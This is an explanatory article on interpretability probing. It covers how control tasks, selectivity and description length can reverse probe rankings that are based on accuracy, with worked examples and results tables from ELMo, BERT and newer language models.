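# How selectivity and description length reverse rankings based on probe accuracy

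## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. The vector at a given layer is called the word's representation at that layer. Nobody designs these vectors by hand, and their individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so researchers have to test indirectly whether a network has learned a property such as the difference between nouns and verbs. They usually train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's representations, without changing the network itself. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, they commonly conclude that the representation encodes the property.

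Different probes reach different accuracies on the same vectors, and a ranking of probes, layers or networks by accuracy can reverse under another score. The two best-known alternatives are selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels, and description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

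### Probes and the tasks they perform

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, describes probing with two functions. The network *f* maps an input *x* to an output, producing the representation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l* in the process. The probe maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a guess at the property *z*. The probe's accuracy depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's labelled data, but a sentence like "layer 3 encodes tense" mentions only the network.

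The simplest common probe is linear. For a word with representation *h* it computes

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where the matrix *A* has one row of weights for each possible label, *b* shifts the resulting scores, and softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts at least one further layer in between:

softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*))

with the shift terms left out for brevity. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Without it the two matrices would multiply out into one and the probe would be linear again; with it, the probe can respond to combinations, such as "this word is *run* and the word before it is *the*". The MLP is the more expressive probe, meaning that it can fit many more functions. It is also much bigger. For a representation of 1,000 numbers and 45 labels, the linear probe has 45,000 weights, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has 1,045,000.

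The most popular probing task is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text, with 45 labels for word classes such as nouns, verbs and pronouns. In "Soon she was running the office", the tagger should mark *soon* as an adverb and *office* as a singular noun. A word type is a distinct word, and a token is one occurrence of it, so a text that contains *the* twice has two tokens of that type. Most types nearly always take the same tag, so a program that ignores context and gives each type its most common tag gets about nine tokens in ten right.

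A harder task is to predict dependency edges, which link each word to its grammatical parent, such as *the* to *office* or *she* to *running*. The probe must identify the parent's position in the sentence.

The studies that introduced the methods mostly probed two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo processes the sentence in both directions with two stacked layers of LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from word to word. BERT is a transformer, in which each word's vector can draw directly on the vectors of all the other words at every layer.

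### Why a high score has two explanations

If no two sentences share a representation, the representation determines the sentence and everything that can be computed from it. In symbols, if *h* = φ(*x*) and φ is one-to-one, then any labelling *t*(*x*) is also a function of *h*, namely *t*(φ⁻¹(*h*)). A sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn that function, whatever the network learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, start from the problem that high accuracy may reflect the representation or may show only that the probe learned the task. A companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

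The premise was long only a plausible assumption, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Their proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' final vectors as a function of the network's weights. Because every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors, then show that gradient descent cannot move randomly drawn weights onto that set. In about five billion comparisons between prompts, they found no two with the same vector, and their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens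 each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without an error.

The theorem does not cover ELMo or BERT, but it does cover networks with random weights. This is awkward for probing because an untrained network meets the premise as fully as a trained one. The theorem also does not imply that the information is easy to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies the remaining difficulty as computing the answer efficiently. A linear probe cannot invert a transformer, so its failure on a network the theorem covers shows only that the probe could not extract the property, not that the property was missing.

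In practice a probe can mislead without inverting anything. The blog post imagines a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose representations separate Q from the rest but do not distinguish R from S. A probe with access to only this distinction would confuse R and S, which would show that the network does not separate them. But real vectors also contain some information about which word they came from. An expressive probe can use this information to memorise, from its training labels, which words are R and which are S. This raises the probe's accuracy and hides the network's failure to distinguish the two.

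A probing experiment can therefore only test a narrower claim than "the network knows parts of speech". According to the blog post, the testable hypothesis is that the representation has features that predict the property, and that a specified family of functions, trained in a specified way on a specified dataset, can use those features to predict the property on held-out examples and do better than with a baseline representation.

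### Probing networks that have learned nothing

An obvious baseline is a network of the same design with random weights, which Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs of the same size on text from the same source with four objectives, including language modelling (predicting the next word) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence), and left other copies untrained. They then froze all the LSTMs and trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict part-of-speech tags from single hidden states. They repeated the probing with 10% and with 1% of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best layer of each kind of LSTM and of a baseline that assigns each word type its most frequent tag.

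| | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional language model | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Autoencoder | 93.1 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Most frequent tag per word type | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all the probe data, the best trained network led the untrained one by 3.2 points, and the untrained network's improvement over the most-frequent-tag baseline was more than half the language model's. With 1% of the data, the lead was 20.3 points, the untrained network fell below the baseline, and the autoencoder and the untrained network swapped ranks. Only the number of labelled sentences available to the probe changed between the two comparisons.

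Zhang and Bowman propose that an untrained LSTM's hidden state retains information about neighbouring words in scrambled form, so a probe with plenty of examples can memorise configurations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and the probes were more accurate on untrained networks than on any trained one. This evidence is indirect, because the tagging probes may not have used the neighbouring words even though the hidden state encodes them. Still, the explanation fits the steep dependence of tagging accuracy on the amount of probe training data, since memorising configurations takes far more examples than reading off an existing feature.

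Later comparisons confirm that probes can do well on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared part-of-speech probes on BERT with the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, and only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is available from the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and found that probes on an untrained copy predicted every property they tested about as well, with scores for drug-likeness within 0.005 of each other.

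Training the probe on less data is a less dependable remedy than it appeared from the 2018 results. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models of electrical brain activity. The untrained version matched or beat the trained one for three of the six models on sleep staging and three of the six on emotion recognition. With a tenth of the labels, the trained model's margin over the untrained one grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and in three of those five the trained model was still not ahead. This may be because the probes were linear and the signals had no recurring words, so there was less to memorise.

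The untrained-model baseline is most informative when the property can't be read directly from the input. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probed transformers on a task that requires following a chain of links through a permutation, so the later steps have to be computed. Probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance throughout, so the signal in the trained models must have come from training.

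### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right but does not measure its confidence. Several alternative scores use three quantities from information theory that do account for confidence. A small invented example is enough to define them.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 word tokens, 50 are nouns and 50 are verbs. The entropy of the tag Z is the average number of bits needed to communicate it, H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), which is 1 bit for an even split. The representation R has only two possible values, M and N. Of the 50 tokens with value M, 45 are nouns, and of the 50 with value N, 45 are verbs. Knowing the value leaves a 90:10 split between the tags, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. This is the conditional entropy, H(Z|R). Mutual information is the reduction in entropy, I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R), which is 0.531 bits here.

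A probe has to estimate the true split. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the correct tag. The following comparison covers three probes that all predict "noun" for M and "verb" for N, but with different confidence.

| Probability given to the guess | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Entropy minus cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
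| 0.90 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish these probes, but cross-entropy penalises the underconfident one and, more heavily, the overconfident one. Cross-entropy is lowest when a probe's probabilities match the true ones, where it equals the conditional entropy. The last column therefore cannot exceed the mutual information. In this sense, as Belinkov puts it, training a probe amounts to estimating mutual information.

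If a representation is lossless, meaning that it determines the input, its mutual information with the tag equals that of the input text. The true mutual information is then the same at every layer of both trained and untrained networks, so it cannot rank them. Any difference between their scores must come from how much a limited probe, trained on limited data, extracts from the representation.

### Which ranking has reversed

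Researchers speak of rankings "flipping" in at least three situations, and what follows from the flip is different in each.

Selectivity can reverse the ranking of two probes trained on the same representation. On the first layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang measured 97.2% part-of-speech accuracy for a linear probe and 97.3% for an MLP, but the linear probe had much higher selectivity. This reversal is relevant to the choice of probe and to how much of the MLP's accuracy might come from its own memorising, but it adds nothing new about what ELMo learned, because both probes used the same vectors. Accuracy gaps between probes can be far larger. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy, while an attention probe, which combines vectors from across the text, reached 87.98%. Part of that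 gap may come from differences in the probes' inputs rather than in their expressiveness.

Comparing layers or networks with one kind of probe does show differences between their representations, but only in what that probe can extract. With the same linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% and its second 96.6%, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The first layer may score higher because parts of speech are easier to read from it, or because the identity of the word is. Belinkov notes that several early studies found the same ordering of representations with simple and complex probes. This looked reassuring, but probes can agree because they all benefit from the same shortcut.

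Hewitt and Liang's MLP predicted dependency edges from ELMo's first layer with 92.3% accuracy. On a version of the task that gave each word type an arbitrary attachment rule, it scored 93.0%. The probe could evidently memorise arbitrary rules from those vectors at least as well as it could recover grammar, so the 92.3% alone is poor evidence that ELMo encodes syntax. The result is not evidence that ELMo lacks syntax either, since a probe that can memorise arbitrary rules may still have relied on real structure where the vectors contained it.

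## Building a control task and ranking probes by selectivity

The arbitrary attachment rules that an MLP learned from ELMo's vectors with 93.0% accuracy are a control task. A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as a real task, but its labels are random, so the network being probed cannot have learned them during its own training. A probe that predicts them well must have learned them from the probe's training examples. Its score therefore measures how much the same probe could have memorised on the real task.

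### The procedure

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang proceed as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tags' real frequencies as probabilities.
3. Give every token the tag drawn for its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train one probe on the real tags, and another of the same design on the control tags, using the same vectors.
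5. Measure both accuracies on held-out text and subtract the control accuracy from the real one to get the selectivity.

The method depends on giving every token of a type the same random label. If each token had its own random label, an expressive probe could fit its training examples but would do no better than chance on new text. With one label per type, the probe can reuse what it memorised whenever it can recognise the word from the vector. It has to learn each type's label separately, because the label for *cat* carries no information about the label for *dog*.

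Hewitt and Liang say that the exact distribution used to draw the control labels isn't crucial. Using the real tag frequencies makes the control labels about as uneven as the real ones, so guessing common tags works about equally well on both tasks. The match is only approximate, because every occurrence of a word gets the same control tag, and a rare tag can become common if it is drawn for *the*.

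Dependency edges need a different control task because each answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences vary in length. Each word type gets one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Suppose that in "Soon she was running the office", *soon* and *the* get "last", *she* and *running* get "itself", and *was* and *office* get "first". The words' control parents are then, in order, *office*, *she*, *soon*, *running*, *office* and *soon*. These links do not form a tree, but that does not matter because accuracy on the real task also counts each word separately.

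The dependency control requires a little more than memorising. The probes score each candidate parent using two vectors, the candidate's and that of the word being attached. To apply the rule "attach to the first word", a probe must detect from a word's vector that the word comes first. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how clearly the vectors encode the start and end of a sentence.

### A worked example and the ceiling

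A toy language has three equally likely labels, noun, verb and other. The random draws give *cats* the label "other", *run* "noun", *a* "verb" and *helps* "verb". Two short sentences, "cats run" and "a run helps", then have these labels:

| Token | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| cats | noun | other |
| run (first sentence) | verb | noun |
| a | other | verb |
| run (second sentence) | noun | noun |
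| helps | verb | verb |

The control label of *run* stays the same even when its real label changes with context. Two of the five control labels match the real ones, about as many as expected by chance.

Suppose that 95% of the tokens in the held-out text belong to types that also occurred in the training text. A probe that has memorised every training type gets all of those right. On the remaining 5% it can only guess, and one guess in three succeeds, so the highest accuracy it can expect on the control task is

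0.95 + 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.967

or about 96.7%. A probe that ignored the vectors would score about 33.3%. Now suppose that a small probe scores 90% on the real task and 50% on the control task, and a large probe scores 92% and 91%. Accuracy puts the large probe ahead by 2 points, but selectivity puts the small one ahead by 40 to 1.

The ceiling for the Penn Treebank is similar. In *TnT*, a paper on a statistical tagger, Brants (2000) found that 2.9% of held-out tokens belonged to word types absent from the training text, averaged over ten splits of the corpus. That suggests a ceiling of 97.1%, plus a few tenths of a point for lucky guesses on unseen words. When Voita and Titov (2020) reran the tagging experiment in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, one of their MLPs reached about this level, scoring 97.2% on control labels when it used ELMo's input layer, where a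 word's vector does not depend on its context.

The ceiling also limits how low selectivity can go. A probe that learned only each type's most common tag would get about 90% of the real tags right. If it memorised the control labels just as thoroughly, it would score about 97% on them, for a selectivity of about −7. A tagging probe with a selectivity near zero has therefore learned more than each word's usual tag.

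When the test words are all new, control accuracy no longer measures memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which followed the Pythia language models through training, had this problem on tasks about the statistics of word sequences. The control probe could not predict labels for types it had never seen. Its score fell below zero, which is possible for some measures other than accuracy, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

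### Two rankings of the same probes

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo with 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences. In the table, MLP-1 has one hidden layer and MLP-2 has two, each with 1,000 units. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scores word *j* as the parent of word *i* by computing *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, where *A* is a matrix of learned weights. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the subtraction.

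| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 raises accuracy by 0.1 points and lowers selectivity by 21.5 points. On the evaluation set of 40,117 tokens, the gain amounts to about 40 tokens and the loss to about 8,600. Voita and Titov found that changing only the random seed could shift the accuracy of a two-layer MLP on these vectors by as much as that gain, from 97.48% to 97.38%. The linear probe and the MLP are effectively tied on accuracy, so ranking them by selectivity is the same as ranking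 them from lowest to highest control accuracy. The linear probe ranks first because it memorises far less.

Memorising each word's tag would give only about 90% accuracy, so it cannot fully explain MLP-1's 97.3%. The linear probe also memorised to some extent, since it predicted 71.2% of the control labels, far more than guessing would achieve. Frequent words make up a large share of any text, so a probe can predict many of the labels correctly by learning those words alone.

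On dependency edges the accuracy gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. Accuracy ranks the probes MLP-2, MLP-1, bilinear, while selectivity ranks them bilinear, MLP-2, MLP-1. The most accurate probe is not the least selective, so there is no simple exchange of one score for the other. Adding the second hidden layer raised real accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered control accuracy by 1.0. When Hewitt and Liang repeated two of these experiments for another comparison in the same paper, the bilinear probe scored 89.7% with a selectivity of 6.7, and MLP-1 scored 92.5% with a selectivity of −1.0. Those shifts are much smaller than the 2.6 points of selectivity between the two MLPs. (The paper's running text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

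MLP-1's negative selectivity on dependency edges is unsurprising because the control rule depends only on the word, while the real parent depends on the whole sentence. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports the same pattern in two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every stage of training for both the length of a word's dependency link and the word's depth in the tree. But it rose steadily during training, and that rise is stronger evidence that the networks were learning syntax than the negative scores are that they weren't.

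### What the subtraction measures

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, restate the problem with cross-entropy in place of accuracy. For a tag Z and a representation R, a probe's cross-entropy is

H(Z) − I(Z;R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits the probe needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. H(Z) is the same for every probe and every representation. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from high mutual information or from a low KL. These terms correspond to the two explanations of a high score, an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task.

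Zhu and Rudzicz then subtract the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's. They assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so the result is the mutual information I(Z;R) plus an error that depends on how much the two KL terms differ. The error is small if the probe fits both tasks about equally well.

That assumption does not hold for labels assigned by word type. Once someone has drawn the labels, a word's control label C is a function of its type, so a representation that identifies the word also determines the label. In that case H(C|R) is zero, and the control cross-entropy consists entirely of the probe's own error, KL꜀. The real cross-entropy is H(Z|R) + KL, so the difference becomes

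KL꜀ − KL − H(Z|R)

Two probes on the same vectors have the same H(Z|R), so selectivity, measured in bits, ranks them by how much worse each one fits the random labels than the real ones. It compares how easily a probe learns the two tasks and does not measure how much information about the tag the vectors contain.

Experiments also show that control accuracy depends on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared three probing methods on a trained model and a random one, and control accuracy dropped substantially on the random model under all three. So the control task measures more than the probe's capacity. The random labels are assigned independently of the network, but the network's vectors can make words easier or harder for the probe to recognise. This is harmless when two probes share the same vectors, but it complicates any comparison of layers or networks.

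### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

Two probes with nearly equal accuracy can make different errors. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes with the default settings and compared which tags each kind confused.

The MLPs' largest advantage over the linear probes was in telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases. For example, the treebank marks *rental* in "rental equipment" as an adjective, which the MLPs got right, but the linear probes labelled it a noun. The distinction is subtle because English also puts nouns in front of other nouns.

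The linear probes were much better than the MLPs at predicting NNP, the tag for singular proper nouns. The MLPs often predicted NNPS, the tag for plural proper nouns, instead. They tended to make this mistake on names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", *Operations* in "Cara Operations Co." and the company name *Dataproducts*. Each of these words looks plural but is part of the name of a single company.

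Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP probe detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combines them into "plural proper noun", which the linear probe is less able to do. If they are right, the MLP made this distinction itself from features in the vectors, and its predictions were a less faithful guide to what the network represents.

The errors fit this hypothesis, but the study did not test it directly. Expressiveness cannot be the whole explanation, because a linear probe can also add evidence for "plural" to evidence for "proper noun". If the vectors encoded those two features cleanly, a linear probe could separate all four noun tags. The ability to combine features may also have helped the MLPs tag *rental* correctly. The study therefore gives a plausible example of how an expressive probe can mislead, but it does not establish that the linear probe is more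 faithful in general.

### Limiting what a probe can memorise

An MLP does not have to be as unselective as the default versions. Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting their probes:

| Restriction | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller rank or hidden layer (default 1,000) | 2 to 45 for tagging, 5 to 100 for dependency edges | Higher selectivity at little cost in accuracy |
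| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | 0.01 to 10 | Effective at the right strength, especially for dependency edges |
| Fewer training sentences | 4,000 and 400 | Effective for tagging, but dependency accuracy fell sharply |
| Dropout, which zeroes random inputs and hidden units during training | 20% to 80% | No consistent benefit for MLPs |
| Early stopping | 1,500 to 50,000 training steps | Little effect on tagging, some benefit for dependency MLPs |

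Restricting the rank of a linear probe means replacing its matrix *A* with a product *LR*, where *R* reduces the representation to a few numbers and *L* computes the label scores from them. At rank 10, the probe predicts one of 45 tags from only ten numbers. A small hidden layer creates a similar bottleneck in an MLP.

Dropout's failure matters because it was the most popular restriction in probing studies. It is usually meant to narrow the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, but memorised word labels hardly create such a gap because the same words recur in the new text. Dropout may even help a probe memorise the labels more reliably. At a rate of 40%, it raised control accuracy on tagging from 92.8% to 93.4% for MLP-1 and from 93.2% to 94.1% for MLP-2.

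Using fewer training sentences raises selectivity partly because they contain fewer word types, so more of the test tokens belong to types whose control labels the probe was never trained on. This lowers the maximum control accuracy even if the probe's capacity to memorise is unchanged. Accuracy on the real task falls less, as long as the probe can learn general rules from a small sample.

Hewitt and Liang then picked one setting for each probe by hand, aiming for both high accuracy and high selectivity. Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, followed by selectivity.

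| Task and probe | Default | 40% dropout | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Dependency, MLP-1 | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

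For tagging, the restrictions more than tripled the selectivity of both MLPs and lowered their accuracy by 0.1 points. The linear probe remained about twice as selective as either. This suggests that the default MLPs were much larger than the task required.

On the dependency task, a small amount of weight decay improved both the accuracy and the selectivity of the bilinear probe, which overtook the hand-picked MLP-1 in accuracy, 91.0% to 90.5%. The accuracy ranking of those two probes therefore depends on their settings as well as their design. MLP-2 stayed ahead at 92.8%, and Hewitt and Liang infer that some of ELMo's syntactic information is not available to a bilinear probe. In their table, the bilinear probe with dropout had more than twice the selectivity of the hand-picked bilinear probe and 0.6 points less accuracy. This contradicts their statement that the right choice of probe gave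 considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases. The method has no rule for trading accuracy against selectivity, so selectivity doesn't determine which of these two bilinear probes is better.

Voita and Titov varied the size of the hidden layer more systematically. The next table shows their test-set results for MLP-1 on part-of-speech tagging, again using ELMo's first layer, with selectivity calculated from the two accuracies.

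| Hidden units | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 97.5 | 91.6 | 5.9 |
| 250 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

Making the hidden layer twenty times smaller lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 10.7 points. Real accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer any of these probes.

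Hewitt and Liang's paper is inconsistent about the size of the hand-picked tagging MLPs, giving 10 hidden units in the results caption and 45 in the text. The 45 is more likely, because the MLPs' control accuracies of 80.6% and 81.7% are close to the 82.0% and 82.7% that Voita and Titov measured using 50 units with one and two hidden layers. The paper also gives two descriptions of the hand-picked dependency MLP-2, one with a hidden layer of 50 units and the other with a weight decay of 0.1.

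The best restrictions differ between networks. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, trying more than 10,000 combinations of settings. A small weight decay of about 0.01 helped, in line with the ELMo results. Stopping training before 24,000 steps could make the probes worse. Smaller probes were usually more selective, but without weight decay, a probe with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than a linear one. A linear probe is a sensible starting point, but it may not be the most selective.

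### The reversal in larger language models

The contrast between linear probes and MLPs also appears in much newer networks. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflectional features such as plural or past tense. They assigned a random label to each word form and compared a linear probe with an MLP of only 64 hidden units. Each cell below gives accuracy, then selectivity, for English at a layer halfway through the network.

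| Model | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 97.7 / 55.6 | 98.3 / 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4 / 48.2 | 97.7 / 41.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97.4 / 41.6 | 97.1 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.9 / 58.9 | 95.6 / 64.7 |

Their tables report accuracy and selectivity for 19 models at this depth. In 11 of them, the MLP was more accurate and the linear probe more selective, as with ELMo. In another six, the linear probe scored higher on both, so the ranking did not reverse. The ranking did reverse for the two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but there the linear probe was more accurate and the MLP more selective.

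The Qwen result may reflect a badly trained MLP. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the MLP predicted only 30.9% of the control labels, against 37.0% for the linear probe, although an MLP should be better at memorising. Li and Subramani found values of up to about 8,000 in this model's middle layers, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama, and such large values can make a neural network hard to train. Even on the real task, the MLP reached only 66.6% accuracy at the model's first layer, against 91.3% for the linear probe. A probe can therefore also have high selectivity because training problems kept it from learning the control task.

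Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict a word's lexeme, or base form, such as *walk* for *walked*. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP was more accurate than the linear probe (85.7% against 79.6%) but less selective (7.9 against 14.6). They interpret the extra accuracy as partly memorisation. However, a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task also largely requires learning one label per word form. It is easier than the control task mainly because related forms such as *walk* and *walked* share a label. Even vectors that identify every word perfectly will give low selectivity on such a task, because they make the control labels easy to learn too.

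## Comparing layers and models when word identity can explain the score

A layer can score higher on selectivity just because a probe has more difficulty identifying words from it. ELMo's two layers swap ranks when selectivity replaces accuracy, more because of a difference in how easily a probe can identify words than because of a difference in part-of-speech information.

### ELMo's two layers and an untrained network

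Hewitt and Liang trained the same default probes on the outputs of ELMo's first layer, ELMo's second layer, and an untrained bidirectional LSTM. The LSTM received ELMo's trained input vectors, which ELMo computes from each word's spelling without using the context, so only the LSTM's way of mixing in the context was random.

Each cell below gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity. The control accuracies follow from subtracting selectivity from real accuracy.

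| Task and probe | Untrained LSTM | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 79.9 / 84.2 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 83.0 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 78.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP-1 | 86.5 / 95.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / 93.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 88.1 / 1.4 |

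With the linear tagging probe, layer 1 leads by 0.6 points of accuracy and layer 2 by 5.4 points of selectivity. Both MLPs show the same reversal. With the bilinear probe, layer 1 leads on both accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and selectivity (6.7 to 6.2). Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective with every probe, which their table contradicts. But the bilinear gap in selectivity is small enough to count as a tie, since the real and control accuracies each differed by more than half a point between their two runs of that probe on layer 1.

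The untrained network had the highest control accuracy in every row, so its random mixing left words easier to recognise than ELMo's trained layers did. With the MLP, it also tagged about as accurately as ELMo's layer 2 (97.1% and 97.0%), but its selectivity was much lower, at 1.6 compared with 8.8. From accuracy alone, a reader might conclude that layer 2 had learned nothing useful for tagging.

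### Where the extra selectivity comes from

Selectivity is a difference, so a change in it has two parts:

change in selectivity = change in real accuracy − change in control accuracy

The next table applies this to the step from layer 1 to layer 2, in percentage points.

| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | −0.6 | −6.0 | +5.4 |
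| Tagging, MLP-1 | −0.3 | −4.6 | +4.3 |
| Dependency, bilinear | −5.2 | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| Dependency, MLP-1 | −3.0 | −5.4 | +2.4 |

Every probe was less accurate on the real task with layer 2. Selectivity rose only when accuracy on the random labels fell even more. For the linear tagging probe, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on the random labels and 0.6 points on tagging, so selectivity rose by 5.4 points.

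The control labels are unrelated to parts of speech, so a drop in control accuracy shows only that words are harder to recognise from layer 2. Suppose someone added noise to layer 1 that blurred the differences between words with the same tag, such as *cat* and *dog*, but left the tags as readable as before. Selectivity would go up, although the noise added no information about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang offer word identity only as an alternative explanation for layer 1's higher accuracy. They make a stronger claim when comparing layer 2 with the untrained network, arguing that a probe on layer 2 cannot rely on word identity as much and must therefore use properties that emerged in training.

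That argument has some force, since the linear probe tagged slightly better on layer 2 than on the untrained network, despite control accuracy that was 10.5 points lower. But the control task, unlike tagging, requires the probe to recognise the exact word. A layer could lose the distinction between *cat* and *dog* and still encode that both are usually nouns. A probe could then give each word its usual tag while failing the control task. We therefore cannot infer from the fall in control accuracy how much of the tagging accuracy came from the context. Layer 2 also does worse on description length, as Voita and Titov needed 103 kilobits to transmit the tags with layer 2 and 85 with layer 1.

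### The same effect in later models

Li and Subramani report linear-probe results at five depths in each of 19 English models. In 18 of them, accuracy on inflectional features and selectivity peak at different depths. Many of the accuracy gaps are under a percentage point, but two models clearly show what changes selectivity. The table gives percentages for these two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeBERTa V3 Large, a relative of BERT. Lexeme accuracy, which is how often a probe correctly predicts a word's base form, separately measures how easily the probe can recognise the word.

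| Model and score | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, inflection accuracy | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| DeBERTa, inflection selectivity | 27.9 | 47.1 | 54.5 | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| DeBERTa, lexeme accuracy | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama, inflection accuracy | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama, inflection selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
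| Llama, lexeme accuracy | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

From a quarter of the way through DeBERTa to its last layer, inflection accuracy falls by 2.7 points and selectivity rises by 21.0. Over the same layers, lexeme accuracy drops from 80.5% to 30.9%, so word identity becomes much harder to decode.

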